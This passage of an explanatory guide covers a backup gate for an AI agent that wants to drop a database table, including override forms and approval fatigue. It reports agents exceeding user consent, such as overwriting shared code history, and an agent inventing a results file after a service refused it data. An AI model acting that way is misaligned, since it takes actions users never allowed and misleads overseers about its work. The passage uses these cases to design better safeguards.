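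Renaming the table instead of dropping it frees no space, because it changes only a short entry in the database's catalogue and leaves the 6 GB of rows in place. Moving files to a quarantine folder on the same disk or marking rows as deleted also frees no space. A file-system snapshot takes up almost no space when the agent makes it, so the gate can accept it as a backup. But the snapshot keeps the old data after the drop, so the drop frees almost nothing.

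| Action | Free space afterwards | Are the orders safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the table | 0.2 GB | Yes |
| Take a snapshot on the same disk, then drop the table | About 0.2 GB | Yes, while the snapshot lasts |
| Dump the table to another machine, then drop it | 6.2 GB | Yes |
| Add 50 GB to the disk | 50.2 GB | Yes |
| Delete 3 GB of files that a program can rebuild | 3.2 GB | Yes |
| Drop the table with no backup | 6.2 GB | No |

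Before trying any of these, someone should find out what filled the disk. If PostgreSQL log files filled it after archiving failed, repairing the archive frees the space, and nobody has to drop anything.

The best option is to back up to another machine, which the shop should have had already. This meets the precondition in full. pg_dump can run on a different computer and connect to the database over the network, so the dump isn't written to the full disk. At 50 MB a second, copying the orders table takes about two minutes. The other machine can also run the restore test.

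If no other machine is available, the shop can add temporary disk space. Most cloud providers can enlarge a disk or attach a new one within minutes. Attaching a new disk is usually better for a short emergency, because many providers let customers enlarge a disk but not shrink it. The shop can write the dump to the new disk, check it, and copy it somewhere permanent before giving the disk back.

**The agent should delete only files that someone has already proved a program can rebuild.** For build files, the agent can run the build on another machine and compare the results with the files on the full disk. For downloaded packages, it can confirm that the same versions are still available. A file's name or folder isn't proof. For example, PostgreSQL's own log of changes looks like a folder of old logs, but deleting files from it can leave the database unable to start. Clearing 3 GB makes enough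 room for the compressed dump, but the shop should still copy the dump to another disk before the drop.

**Overriding the gate** is the last resort, for when the other options have failed and the disk is close enough to full that proceeding is the smaller risk.

### What an override has to specify

An override is a recorded decision by an authorised person to run one denied action without the backup. It might look like this:

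| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | Dana Reyes, database administrator |
| Action | Drop the table "orders", internal number 16412, on the live server, once |
| Effect | Permanently removes 20 million rows and the accountants' view |
| Backup | No usable backup of this table exists. If we need it later, we may not be able to restore it. |
| Reason | The live disk will be full in 40 minutes, and the other three exits failed |
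| Expiry | 14:20, ten minutes after approval |

The approval must come from an individual, because a shared account called "operations" leaves nobody responsible. The agent must not be able to fill in the approval form or press the button. Sankar and colleagues' LeanGuard binds a user's confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the data at that moment, and accepts it only once. Cordon's rules similarly tie each approval to one action, one destination and a limited time.

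The statement that the backup failed should be a plain sentence that the person can't miss. A label such as "backup status: degraded" obscures the failure, which is what makes the override different from an ordinary approval.

The action has to be stated explicitly because people and software both interpret vague consent too broadly. Anthropic's automatic check failed to block 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but accepted a loosely related remark as permission. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the check treated that as consent to overwrite the project's shared history.

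An override waives only the requirement for a verified backup, so the gate's other checks still apply. The log entry should contain everything in the form, so that someone who finds the orders missing next spring can see who approved the override and why.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Overrides depend on a person paying attention, which may not happen. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's post on auto mode, which describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve.

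The 93% approval rate doesn't show this by itself, because most prompts may deserve approval. Suppose a user gets 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, plus 60 harmless ones because they'd rather do the job another way. A careless user refuses 70 at random and on average stops fewer than one dangerous prompt. Both users approve 93% of the prompts. If only the dangerous prompts deserved refusal, the ideal rate would be 99%.

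The important measure is how many dangerous requests people refuse, which Anthropic tested in a study published in August. By then, the approval rate had risen to 97%. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

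This is far better evidence of careless approval than the 93%, especially the decline during a session. It may still exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and so had less to lose, and because Anthropic was making the case for its own automatic check. Users also seem to take some decisions seriously. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

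*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar drift over a longer period among 400 people who did 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer detailed comments. Some of that could be justified trust, but in the same projects their approval of code written by people fell.

Prompts can also be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. The override form therefore describes that effect in words and numbers.

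*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more decisions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe. The harness should therefore try the automatic responses before the backup gate sends a request to the administrator, so that the administrator sees perhaps a dozen requests a month and has time to read each one. If the number grows to a dozen a day, the shop should repair its backups, since no reviewer will keep reading the same form with care.

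The shop can measure the administrator's attention the way Anthropic did. The harness can occasionally send an override request for a table that is obviously in use, with the drop disabled so that approving it does nothing. An administrator who approves three of these in a row needs fewer requests or a clearer form.

### Stopping with the task incomplete

If nobody approves an override, the agent has to stop and be honest that it did. *AgentAbstain* (2026) defines an agent whose essential tool has failed as stopping properly if it reports the failure and states that it can't complete the task. The agent doesn't stop properly if it works around the failure and presents the result as complete, or if it invents the missing information. By that standard, an agent that renames the orders table instead of dropping it has to say so.

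Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent tasks that required data from a service, which then refused access. When the agent received only the service's error, it wrote a results file anyway in 5 of 12 runs, so it must have made up the data. When a new message explained that the error was permanent and told the agent to inform the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file. The test was small, with twelve runs of two models, but adding such a message takes almost no effort.

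Stopping is easier if the agent hasn't already done part of the work. Suppose the agent removes the order history page from the shop's website and deletes the code that reads the old orders before it asks to drop the table. A refusal at that point leaves customers without their order history and saves no space. The agent should request the backup at the start of the task, before it changes anything that depends on the table being gone.

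The final report should go to the developer as well as the administrator. It should list what the agent finished, what it left alone, what it changed temporarily, and what has to happen before someone can try again. Once the backup works, the developer can ask for the drop again, and the gate restarts with a new dump.
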